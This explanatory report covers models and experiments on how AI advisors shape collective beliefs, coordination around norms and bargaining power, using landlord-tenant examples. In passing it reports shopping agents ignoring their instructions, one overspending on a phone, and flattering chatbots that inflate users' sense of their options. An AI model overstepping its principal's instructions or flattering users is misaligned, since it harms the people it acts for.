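| No advisor | – | – | – | – | 0.333 | 0.167 |
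| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.361 | 0.465 | 0.035 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.361 | 0.396 | 0.104 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.294 | 0.149 | 0.351 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.294 | 0.246 | 0.254 |

Slow updating magnifies the effect of the training weights. The slow advisor does better than the fast one when the weights are equal and worse when they are lopsided. As ρ approaches 1, the consensus approaches the advisor's first output, so the gap approaches 0 with equal weights and 0.4 with lopsided weights.

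Because Ann started at 0 and Ben at 1, the consensus equals Ben's share of the influence. Ann and Ben listen to each other as before, but equal training weights and slow updating raise Ben's share from 33% to 47%, while the lopsided weights cut it to 15%. Whoever sets the weights can therefore shift influence between people, and may gain from doing so.

The slow advisor's good result depends on the generous assumption that it trained on Ann's and Ben's signals before they talked. If it had first trained after they settled on 0.333, any set of weights would have produced 0.333, and the advisor would have changed nothing. Real models train mostly on text by people who have been reading and arguing for years, so some of the independent evidence has probably been lost before training starts.

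### Why no setting works everywhere

A developer doesn't know exactly who talks to whom, or which groups rely on its chatbot. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore asked whether a single set of training weights could improve learning across many possible societies. They divided people into a majority and a minority, where π is the ratio of their sizes. Segregation, *h*, is how many times more likely a link is within a group than between groups. The training weights reduce to one number, α, the share given to the majority.

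The proof establishes a threshold for how fast the advisor updates. If the advisor updates faster than this, the set of α values that improve learning in every society considered has measure zero, so it contains no interval, however narrow. If the advisor updates more slowly, such an interval exists. The societies considered cover a range of segregation and every combination of reliance in the two groups. The proof also shows that the threshold value of ρ is at least 0.5.

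Unequal reliance on the advisor causes much of the trouble. In one example, the majority is twice the size of the minority, links are 45 times likelier within groups than between them, and updating is fast (ρ = 0.1). If the minority follows the advisor almost completely and the majority ignores it, the paper's formulas require α below about 9%. With a higher α, the minority absorbs the majority's views through the advisor while the majority hears almost nothing in return. Setting α to two-thirds, the majority's true share of the population, would give the majority 97% of the influence.

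If the majority follows the advisor and the minority ignores it, the minority never changes its views, and α has to exceed about 92% to stop those views from taking over. The other situation requires α below 9%, so no single value works in both. When ρ is 0.99, however, any α between about 58% and 68% improves learning in both situations.

These are extreme situations, and the theorem's proof relies on a similarly strong assumption, that the range of segregation extends beyond 20π, or 40 in this example. The researchers describe that condition as sufficient but not necessary. They also show that when the network and the pattern of reliance are known, some range of training weights always improves learning, however fast the advisor updates. A developer that could measure who uses its chatbot might choose suitable weights and change them as usage changed.

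The model's rounds don't correspond to any particular length of time either. If people exchange views daily and a developer replaces its AI model twice a year, the advisor updates slowly relative to those exchanges. A chatbot that searches the web for this morning's posts updates much faster, even if nobody has retrained its underlying AI model.

### Correcting for a majority

When the two groups rely on the advisor equally, the consensus is a weighted average of α and the consensus that people would reach without AI. Under the ideal, each person has the same influence, so a majority twice the minority's size should have two-thirds of the total. It does in a well-mixed society, but as segregation grows, its share rises toward π² ÷ (π² + 1), which is 80% here, because members of the larger group mostly hear one another.

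The table shows the learning gap for a majority of this size, with β at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5.

| Segregation (*h*) | No advisor | α = 0.9 | α = 2/3 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (well mixed) | 0 | 0.039 | 0 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.092 | 0.132 | 0.066 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 0.129 | 0.204 | 0.036 | 0.156 |

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that an α above 80% always makes learning worse in such a society, and that the damage grows with segregation. The majority already has too much influence, and the advisor adds to it.

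An α below 50% favors the minority, but it corrects the imbalance between the groups only when segregation is moderate and people don't rely on the advisor too much. In a well-mixed society there is no imbalance to correct, so the extra weight creates one. At moderate segregation, the extra weight roughly offsets the imbalance that segregation causes. When the groups hardly talk, the advisor becomes the main link between them, and the consensus moves so close to α that the minority ends up with too much influence. A company that boosted an underrepresented group's writing by a fixed amount could help in one country and do harm in another.

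In this simpler setting, weighting each group by its share of the population never widens the gap. But this policy fails once the groups rely on the advisor very differently, as the 97% figure shows.

### Many local advisors or one global advisor

Before chatbots, people often took advice from sources that specialized in one place or subject, such as a local newspaper or a professional association. Acemoglu and colleagues compared these local advisors with a single global one.

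Suppose city residents have direct experience only of rental deposits, and farmers in a smaller district only of grazing leases. The correct belief on each subject has a value of 1, and people who know nothing about a subject start at 0. A local advisor on deposits trains only on the beliefs of city residents, who rely on it more than farmers do. The advisor on grazing works the same way for the farmers.

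Under these conditions, local advisors improve learning on both subjects compared with having no advisor. If one global advisor replaces them, learning gets worse on at least one subject. This follows because the final belief about deposits equals the city's share of influence, and the final belief about grazing equals the farmers' share. With a global advisor, these are shares of the same total, so the two learning gaps always add up to 1. Local advisors can give each community extra influence on the subject it knows, which brings the sum below 1.

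| Arrangement | Gap on deposits | Gap on grazing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 0.241 | 0.759 | 1 |
| One global advisor (α = 2/3) | 0.295 | 0.705 | 1 |
| Two local advisors | 0.120 | 0.440 | 0.560 |

These figures assume that the city is twice the size of the farming district, *h* is 5 and ρ is 0.5. Everyone gives the global advisor a weight of 0.3. Each community gives its own local advisor a weight of 0.3 and the other community's advisor 0.1.

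The setup favors local advisors in two ways. First, people who know nothing about a subject start with a belief of 0 and then average it in as though it were evidence, whereas a farmer who had never rented a flat might say so. Second, a "global" advisor uses the same training weights for every subject, but a large language model could learn mostly from housing lawyers about deposits and mostly from farmers about grazing. One company's chatbot would then resemble a collection of local advisors. Whether today's models do this well enough is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't address.

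### Stubborn people and rival advisors

The model guarantees a consensus because the people in it have no lasting attachment to their first opinions. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an extension of DeGroot's, people keep returning to their first opinions. Without an advisor, if Ann and Ben each give a permanent weight of 20% to the case they started with, they settle at different opinions, 0.24 and 0.53. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) notes that such stubbornness usually prevents consensus.

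Stubbornness may also protect a group from errors that build up as its members exchange messages. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) simulated groups of language models, each of which slightly distorted beliefs when putting them into words. Groups whose members freely averaged their beliefs compounded these distortions into a confident but wrong consensus, while groups anchored to their starting views drifted much less. An advisor can also anchor its user. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), an AI system aligned with a user's past values keeps pulling the user back toward them and lags behind when those values change.

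Acemoglu and colleagues leave competition between global advisors to future work, but one simple case follows from their equations. If two advisors update at the same speed and everyone divides their reliance between them in the same proportions, the two have the same effect as one advisor with the average of their training weights. If one advisor's training weights favor Ann and the other's equally favor Ben, the slants would cancel out. Three advisors with the same slant would do as much damage as one. Competition therefore helps to the extent that rivals learn from different people, which two chatbots trained on much the same web pages may not do.

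Reliance is also constant in the model, so people keep trusting an advisor however badly it performs. A landlord who loses a case after following a chatbot's advice would probably trust it less next time.

### Whether new evidence breaks the loop

After the first round, nobody in this model learns anything new about the world. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) shows that under either DeGroot's rule or the Friedkin–Johnsen version, no belief can leave the range of the starting beliefs. If every tenant in a city thinks a deposit claim takes between ten and twenty weeks, and it really takes four, averaging their beliefs will never bring anyone's estimate below ten weeks.

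In other models, people keep receiving new evidence. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) describes one in which people update on their own new observations using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, and then average the results with their neighbors' beliefs. Under certain conditions, such a group succeeds in pooling its information.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) reached a bleaker result in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, even though the people in their model collect new evidence forever. They define lock-in as one set of beliefs becoming and staying dominant while the alternatives fade away. They hypothesize that the feedback loop between people and AI will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs.

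Each person tells the advisor what they believe and how confident they are. The advisor combines these reports and broadcasts the result. People treat the result as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own reports. This double counting makes them more confident, they report that higher confidence, and the process repeats.

Let λ₁ be the advisor's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the advisor, where 1 means taking a report at full strength. When confidence passes from the advisor to *N* − 1 people and back, it is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, the repeated confidence fades and beliefs converge on the truth. If it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while new observations add only a constant amount each round, so early errors outweigh everything that people learn later. With 100 people, this happens if both trust levels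 exceed 0.1.

That low threshold depends on the advisor adding up everyone's confidence. If the advisor averaged the reports instead, λ₁ would be 1/100 and lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 1, so people would have to trust the advisor more than their own observations. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. They also note that fact-checking and abilities that models acquire independently of humans work against lock-in, but they include neither in their analysis.

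#### Simulated people

Qiu and colleagues then had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinion and broadcast a summary, and the people revised their views. On all four topics, opinions started spread out and converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9.

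Language models are doubtful stand-ins for people in this kind of test. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) found in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* that groups of models typically reach a consensus, but that it depends strongly on the subject and the models' built-in biases and hardly at all on their starting opinions. The simulated population may therefore have converged because it consisted of 100 copies of one model with the same biases. It also received no outside evidence, which Qiu's team lists as something to add.

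#### Real conversations

The usage data come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a site mirroring ChatGPT. The team extracted the concepts from users' messages, focused on the 2.5% that concerned morality, politics or religion, and measured how widely these were spread across a tree of related ideas.

Over time, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team also tested whether diversity turned downward when the site switched to a new version of a model, since each version had trained on more recent human data. On the main measure, it did at all three switches they could study. But when they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who was writing, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall, and the main measure narrowly missed significance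 (*p* = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They could have occurred without a loop if a new version answered differently, for example by refusing more requests, and users then asked about other things. The concepts in a message also don't show what its author believes. A student who asks for help with an essay on euthanasia, for example, may have no opinion about it.

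WildChat's users may also be unusual. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that they differ enough from users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot that findings from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user. The data are therefore consistent with a feedback loop but don't show that one exists. Qiu's team suggests randomized experiments, perhaps with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

### Retraining on text that AI has influenced

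Researchers have better evidence about what the loop does to models. When a model trains repeatedly on its own output, quality can deteriorate, a process known as model collapse. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) investigated the cause using a model that keeps learning while it writes. When the same model wrote the text and learned from it, the text became almost entirely repetitive, scoring 0.99 on a measure of repeated phrases. When a frozen copy wrote the text and a separate copy learned from it, the score stayed below 0.01. Nearly all the damage therefore came from training the model on text it wrote after it had changed, rather than from training on machine-written text in general.

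A chatbot that learns from forum posts is in a milder version of this loop, since people choose what to post and add their own ideas. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated 100 authors writing with help from a shared model. The variety of their language fell in every version of the simulation, and fell faster and further when the model kept updating on what they wrote. Updating on each author's own writing instead of the whole group's tripled the variety that remained, from 0.057 to 0.171. Applied to beliefs, this kind of personalization could also preserve each person's mistakes.

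*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews research suggesting such a loop, but reports that studies most consistently attribute the narrow range of today's answers to post-training, the later tuning on examples and ratings. The narrow range is therefore not in itself a sign that the loop is at work. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lists remedies available to developers: keeping real data in the training mix and filtering generated text by verification.

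### Advisors that check their answers

AI systems in 2026 can search court records, run code and train on problems whose answers a program can check. A model in which an advisor only averages opinions leaves all of this out. To see how much it matters, suppose we change the example of Ann and Ben slightly, so that in each round a tenth of what the advisor newly learns comes from verified results and the rest from Ann and Ben, as before.

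Everyone then ends up believing the truth, whatever the training weights, because the truth is the only value at which beliefs stop changing. This holds even if the truth lies outside the range of the starting beliefs. Fast updating now helps because it spreads the verified results sooner. With a reliance of 0.3, the distance from the truth halves about every 30 rounds when ρ is 0.1, and about every 90 rounds when ρ is 0.9.

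The same arithmetic applies to a faulty check. If the verified results are all wrong by the same amount, everyone converges on that error just as surely. This could happen if the court database leaves out cases that settled, for example. Rival advisors that use the same database would converge on the same error.

Checking also works better for some beliefs than for others. A program can confirm a calculation within seconds, and court records can show how long deposit claims take, but no test can establish whether a deposit rule is fair. Some evidence, such as court judgments about faded paint, exists only because people act, and there could be less of it if people with good advice stop finding things out for themselves. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, analyzes this possibility in a separate model.

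## How a common advisor affects beliefs about other people

Many institutions depend more on what people expect others to do than on what they think is true. A landlord may know that the law forbids charging for faded paint and still charge for it, because other landlords do and tenants seldom object. Such expectations are second-order beliefs, like those that kept residents silent about bribes in the earlier example. An AI advisor can change these beliefs directly, by telling users what other people do, or indirectly, when users guess that other people got the same answer.

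### Common knowledge, focal points and hidden preferences

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose a city writes to each tenant about a new deposit rule. Every tenant may know the rule, but none can be sure that the neighbors opened their letters. If an official instead announces the rule at a meeting, the tenants see one another hear it. Tenants who would challenge a landlord only if their neighbors joined them are more likely to act after the meeting than after the letters.

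In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the game theorist Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies work this way because each spectator sees the rest of the crowd watching. Morris and Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) cites Chwe's evidence from advertising. Advertisers pay more per viewer to reach a large audience, and the companies that pay this higher price tend to sell goods that people value partly because others know about them.

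People can sometimes coordinate without any announcement by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out so that each person expects the others to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea in 1960. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Eiffel Tower as a place to meet in Paris. Two friends who lost each other there might both go to the tower, although many street corners would serve as well.

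Second-order beliefs can also be badly wrong, because people hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) gives the example of students who say they are enthusiastic about heavy drinking to fit in. If many students do this, each may believe that the others mean it. This situation, in which people systematically misjudge one another's attitudes, is called pluralistic ignorance.

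Gavrilets and colleagues model a person who can publicly back a new norm (*x* = 1), back the old one (*x* = −1) or stay silent (*x* = 0). The value of each choice is

*u* = *bx* − *c*|*x*| + *k*₁*yx* + *k*₂*ỹx*.

Here *b* is the material benefit of the new norm and *c* is the cost of taking a public position. The person's own attitude is *y*, and *ỹ* is their estimate of the average attitude, both on a scale from −1 (for the old norm) to 1 (for the new). The two *k*s measure how much each attitude matters to them.

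Suppose someone mildly favors the new norm (*y* = 0.4) but thinks others oppose it (*ỹ* = −0.6), with *b* = 0, *c* = 0.1 and both *k*s equal to 1. Backing the new norm is worth −0.3 to them, silence 0, and backing the old norm 0.1, so they will publicly defend a norm they dislike. If they learned that the average attitude was also 0.4, backing the new norm would be worth 0.7. A hidden majority that learns its size can therefore change its public behavior very quickly.

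### Why people lean on a public signal

A public signal is information that everyone receives and knows that others receive. Morris and Shin studied what happens when people have both a public signal and private information.

Suppose landlords are deciding what share of a repainting bill to charge. Each wants to charge what a court would allow, θ, without straying far from other landlords. Landlord *i* therefore chooses

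*a*ᵢ = (1 − *r*)Eᵢ(θ) + *r*Eᵢ(*ā*),

where Eᵢ means that landlord's best estimate, *ā* is the average charge, and *r* is the strength of the wish to match others. All the landlords have read the same guide, which is the public signal. Each also has private experience of a few disputes. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If the guide has precision α and private experience has precision β, the weight that each landlord gives the guide is

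α ÷ (α + β(1 − *r*)).

Now suppose that a court would allow 20%, but the guide wrongly gives 40%. The landlords' experiences vary but are right on average, and the two sources are generally equally precise.

| Wish to match others (*r*) | Weight on the guide | Average charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 37% |

A landlord whose own experience suggests 20%, and who gives it the same weight as the guide's 40%, estimates that a court would allow 30%. But the other landlords have read the guide too, so their average estimate is probably about 35%, and they expect one another's estimates to be higher still. The guide's weight rises because each further step in this reasoning brings the expectation closer to 40%. People who stop after one step, assuming that the others follow their own best estimates, rely on the guide less. At *r* = 0.8, they give it a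 weight of 0.70 instead of 0.83.

An error in the guide does more damage than an error in one landlord's experience. Across thousands of landlords, private errors in opposite directions cancel out, but everyone shares the guide's error, and their wish to match one another magnifies it. All the landlords are behaving sensibly given what they know.

Morris and Shin concluded that more precise public information can leave people worse off. In their model, one person's gain from matching others is another's loss, so society gains nothing from matching. When matching does benefit society, as when drivers choose a side of the road, even an arbitrary public signal can help.

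### When better public information does harm

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on the original article, showed that harm requires unusual conditions. Raising the precision of the public signal lowers welfare only if

α ÷ β < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*).

The right-hand side is at most 1/8, at *r* = 3/4. A slight improvement in public information therefore does harm only if private information is more than eight times as precise. At *r* = 5/8 or 7/8, private information must be more than 10⅔ times as precise, and if *r* is 1/2 or less, the improvement never does harm. Svensson also showed that a public signal as precise as people's private information is always better than no public signal.

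Svensson was writing about central banks, which usually know more about the economy than any one trader does. A chatbot probably has a similar advantage over most tenants on national deposit law. But it may have no advantage on how a particular landlord or local judge behaves, which a long-standing tenant could know much better.

In their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions but questioned the underlying assumption that errors in private signals are unrelated to the error in the public signal. A flawed conventional wisdom would affect both. In their example, *r* is 0.5, and the public signal's error is either its own or partly shared with people's private signals.

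| Public signal | Variance of its error | Average squared error of people's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of private errors | 1 | 0.35 |
| Shares an error, twice as precise | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Shares an error, five times as precise | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The last two rows follow from their formulas. Doubling the precision of the signal can make people's actions less accurate if it also introduces the shared error. In the last row, which Svensson thought was the more sensible case, the gain in precision outweighs the harm from the shared error. The middle row is a reason for caution about AI advice, since a tenant's "own" knowledge may have come indirectly from the same chatbot.

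### Whether an AI advisor is a public signal

A chatbot answers each user privately, so its answers are not a public signal in Morris and Shin's sense. Suppose each landlord gets the 40% figure from a chatbot instead of a guide and assumes that nobody else has asked. Each then expects the other landlords' experience to average out to whatever a court would allow, so wanting to match them gives no extra reason to rely on the chatbot. The weight on the chatbot's figure stays at 0.50 and the average charge at 30%, even when *r* is 0.8. Privacy removes the extra error that comes from landlords trying to match each other, but they are still all wrong in the same direction.

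As landlords realize that others consult the same chatbot, the average charge rises toward the 37% in the table. They could learn this from news reports about how many people use it, or from a trade magazine that prints its answer. A landlord can also ask the chatbot what a tenant in the same dispute should do, to get some idea of what the tenant has read. But the landlord's guess is uncertain, because chatbots adapt their answers to each user. Conlon and Schwardmann found that personalized advice can still make people's choices more similar, but they may not notice.

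They may also underestimate how popular AI advice is. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey and three laboratory experiments in which people consistently thought others viewed AI less favorably than they themselves did, and this made them less willing to adopt it. If people also underestimate how much others use AI, they could keep thinking of a widely used advisor as a private source for some time.

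Private advice can coordinate behavior, at least when people interact repeatedly. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025), 129 people played rival firms in groups of three. In each of 25 rounds, each chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Ordinary competition leads each firm to produce 24.75 units, while producing 16.5 each would give the three the highest joint profit at their customers' expense.

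Some players received separate recommendations from an algorithm, either aimed at the competitive output level or biased 8.25 units below it. By the last round, players with biased advice were producing about 6 units less than players without advice and earning more, even though each saw only their own recommendation. Other groups received a shared recommendation aimed at the competitive level, and they followed it less closely than players followed separate recommendations with the same aim. No group received advice that was both shared and biased, so the experiment doesn't show whether a shared recommendation would have helped players collude. The algorithm was a formula with some random variation, though the instructions compared it to ChatGPT.

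### Reporting what others do and advising people one by one

In a hypothetical town with 100 landlords, 20 always return deposits in full and 20 never do. The other 60 return them in full only if they expect at least half of all landlords to, although all 60 would prefer a town where most deposits come back, because it attracts better tenants. There are two stable outcomes, one where 80 landlords return deposits in full and one where only 20 do.

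At the moment, 34 of the 60 are optimistic enough to return deposits, so 54 landlords do so in total. If an advisor tells every landlord this number, the remaining 26 will join in and the total will rise to 80. If the advisor instead relies on old data and reports 45, the 34 optimists will stop and the total will fall to 20. A survey the following year would then make the report of 45 look too high, even though it was too low when the advisor gave it. If landlords had relied on separate guesses, some would have guessed above 50 and others below, and they would not all have changed their behavior together.

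An accurate report can also have bad results. If only 45 landlords had been returning deposits, a correct report would have had the same effect as the mistaken one. Some good customs may survive partly because people overestimate how common they are.

Suppose the town has settled at 20, and each of the sixty asks an advisor what to do. Given how the others behave, each does best by keeping part of the deposit. An advisor that serves each user well will therefore tell all sixty to do so, which will help keep the town at 20, though none of them wants it there.

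The advisor could instead tell all sixty landlords to return deposits in full. If they all complied, they would all be better off. But a landlord who doesn't know about the other 59 conversations still expects only 20 landlords to comply, and has good reason to ignore the advice. Making the recommendation publicly would help, because each landlord would know the others had received it. Even then, people may refuse to follow a recommendation that benefits others much more than themselves, as Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) showed for games in which coordination pays the players unequally.

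### Experiments with AI in coordination games

A common advisor can help people coordinate where rival advisors would hinder them. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) uses a game in which four people each divide 20 hours between a private project and a group project. Each private hour earns one coin. The group project pays each person 1.6 coins for every hour put in by the lowest contributor. If all four contribute all 20 hours, each earns 32 coins, and if none contribute, each earns 20.

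The researchers asked each of two chatbots for advice on this game 100 times. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 81 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing all 20 hours 95 times. Four people who all followed Gemini's usual advice would do best. If one of them followed ChatGPT's instead, that person would earn 20 coins and the other three would earn nothing.

In the experiment, the researchers compared two groups of participants who were not allowed to use AI. Those who knew that nobody in their group could use it contributed 12.6 hours on average, while those who knew that others might use it contributed 10.4, or 18% less. The second group also expected others to contribute less, 9.4 hours instead of 11.4. When participants could say how much they would contribute for each possible contribution by others, about 85% in both conditions gave more when others gave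 more. The possibility of AI advice therefore seems to have mainly changed what people expected of one another. The difference was only modestly significant (*p* = 0.03), and the researchers had predicted the opposite, that AI would make people more confident of reaching the best outcome.

People may also cooperate more when advice comes from a person than when it comes from generative AI. *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024) found this in stag hunts, games in which cooperation pays best if both players choose it, but acting alone is safer.

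AI systems that act for people could coordinate more easily than the people themselves. Ballestero and colleagues gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When the aim was to give the same answer as another player of the same kind, copies of one model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. Different models also matched more often than people, but by a smaller margin. When the aim was to give a different answer, copies of one model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Two friends who let their assistants choose a meeting place would therefore probably find each other, but a hundred tenants who let their assistants choose which flat to apply for might all apply for the same one.

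Results from such simple questions may not carry over to riskier decisions. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund, which is more attractive if others are withdrawing too. The simulated investors understood the structure of the problem but held different beliefs about it, which weakened their coordination.

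### Correcting false beliefs about what others think

A trusted common source could help people leave a bad equilibrium that rests on a misunderstanding of each other. For example, in a survey of 125 countries, 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people thought only 43% were.

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested whether AI could identify where people misjudge each other's support for climate action. Four models were given information about each country, including how many people were actually willing to contribute, and asked to predict how many its residents thought were willing. Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by about 5 percentage points on average and Llama 4 Maverick by about 7, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were off by 13 and 15. Predictions were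 less accurate for poorer countries and those with less internet access. The better models could help a government decide where a correction is most needed, although the most important figure, the true level of support, came from a survey.

AI models can predict how people judge everyday manners well without survey results. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compares four models with Americans who rated how appropriate 555 behaviors were, such as laughing at a job interview. Each model's predictions were closer to the average ratings than at least 96% of the participants' own ratings were. The comparison favors the models, because the participants were giving their own opinions, not guessing the average.

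The models' errors also tended to go in the same direction, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.60. For example, three of the four models rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did. The researchers suggest that people were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a solitary activity.

Hidden preferences are harder to handle, because an advisor trained on public writing learns what people are willing to say in public. Where most people only pretend to support a norm, the advisor may present that support as real, which gives each user another reason to keep pretending. Anonymous surveys would help where they exist and the advisor uses them. People's attitudes also change faster than their beliefs about other people's attitudes. In Gavrilets and colleagues' model, that delay is enough to produce pluralistic ignorance even when nobody lies or stays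 silent. An advisor trained on old text could prolong the delay.

Whether a correction has to be public depends on what holds people back. Someone who only fears disapproval may speak up after learning privately that most people agree with them, as in the earlier calculation. Someone who will act only if others do must also believe that those others have learned the same thing. Powdthavee and Geiger describe the evidence on corrections as mixed, with larger effects where the misperception is large. Culture may also matter. In Gavrilets and colleagues' model, accurate information works best in societies that tolerate deviation from norms, while in stricter societies it helps more to make speaking up safer, for example through anonymity or legal protection.

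## How AI advice shifts bargaining power

Rules mostly change a little at a time, and North thought they change where the bargaining power of the people involved makes change easiest. A landlords' association that can't get a deposit law repealed may still persuade a ministry to narrow the definition of ordinary wear. People who do badly in the market can also take their complaint to a legislature or a court. North noted that this would not be worth the trouble if bargaining power were the same in politics as in the economy, but a tenant who usually has less money than a landlord has an equal vote.

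The political scientist Jack Knight's *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1993) explains institutions as by-products of disputes over who gets what, in which one side has more power than the other. Nobody has to design the resulting rules. If most landlords can wait out a dispute over paint, and most tenants need the deposit for their next flat, tenants will keep settling for half, and eventually half will be the custom. Moe's *Power and Political Institutions* similarly argued that institutions may be structures of power as well as of cooperation, good for some people and bad for others.

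If Knight is right, AI advice could change rules just by changing what each side gets in many small deals, without making people's beliefs more alike.

### Outside options

Bargaining power is a party's ability to get a larger share of a gain or a more favorable rule. Much of it comes from the party's outside option, which is what it gets if the two sides reach no agreement.

Suppose a sale would create a gain of 100. Without it, the buyer would get 0, while the seller could sell to another customer and get 20. In the simplest theory, each side receives the value of its outside option and the two split the remaining 80 equally, so the buyer gets 40 and the seller 60. If a chatbot then finds the buyer another supplier, worth 30, the buyer gets 55 and the seller 45. If the seller's chatbot then finds a better customer, worth 50, the split returns to 40 and 60.

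| Who has advice | Buyer's option | Seller's option | Left to split | Buyer gets | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Buyer | 30 | 20 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Both | 30 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

The buyer's share is (gain + buyer's option − seller's option) ÷ 2, so only the difference between the options matters. Advice that raises both options by the same amount doesn't change the split, although each side would lose less by walking away.

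People bargain based on what they think their alternatives are. A tenant who doesn't know about small-claims court negotiates as if they had no alternative, and a chatbot can correct that. But a flattering chatbot can also lead people to overestimate their alternatives. For example, a deal might be worth 100 in total to a seller whose alternative is worth 50 and a buyer whose alternative is worth 30. If the buyer believes their alternative is worth 60, the two sides together expect at least 110 from the deal. They will walk away, although a deal would have left them 20 better off in total.

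### AI on one side of the table or both

Advice affects a bargain only if people follow it. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played games in groups of three, trading colored chips that each player valued differently. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help: an advisor that recommended trades, a coach that commented on the player's own proposals, and a delegate that traded on the player's behalf.

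Players preferred the advisor (44%) to the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly raised a group's total gain. The AI's proposals created more joint gain than people's own in every version, but players with an advisor or a coach changed or ignored many of them. The delegates also raised the gains of players who were trading without AI by 21.6%, because they made better offers to everyone. This is easier in a game where many trades benefit both sides than in a dispute over one sum of money, where the tenant loses any amount the landlord keeps.

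When AI agents bargain with each other, the stronger model often gets a better deal. In December 2025, Anthropic let its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four parallel markets. In two of them, Anthropic randomly gave each person an agent running either Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $38 with Haiku as the seller's agent and $65 with Opus.

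People with the weaker agent, Haiku, mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, and 11 of them preferred their results with Haiku. People who asked for an aggressive agent also set higher asking prices, and once the researchers accounted for this, the request made no significant difference.

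An earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), found a smaller loss in retail haggling. Buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more, according to *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, Stanford HAI's article about the study. Some agents also ignored their instructions. One bought a phone for $900 when the buyer had hoped to spend $500.

#### Whether the model or the instructions matter more

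Other experiments gave the instructions a larger role. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for an AI agent that would buy or sell a used car. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a price of $20,000 would split the gains equally. Everyone had the same goal and could test their instructions as often as they liked.

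When AI agents negotiated for people, the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, although one might expect agents built on a common model to behave alike. According to slides by Imas and colleagues, measured characteristics of the people instructing the agents explained about 17% of the variation, and better models made "not much of a difference". The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest it could become a new source of inequality.

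Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all used the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations across scenarios such as a landlord negotiating with a tenant. Agents with warm instructions reached more deals but claimed less in each, while those with dominant instructions claimed more in the deals they reached. The warm agents did better overall in negotiations over several issues, where failing to agree meant losing a larger gain.

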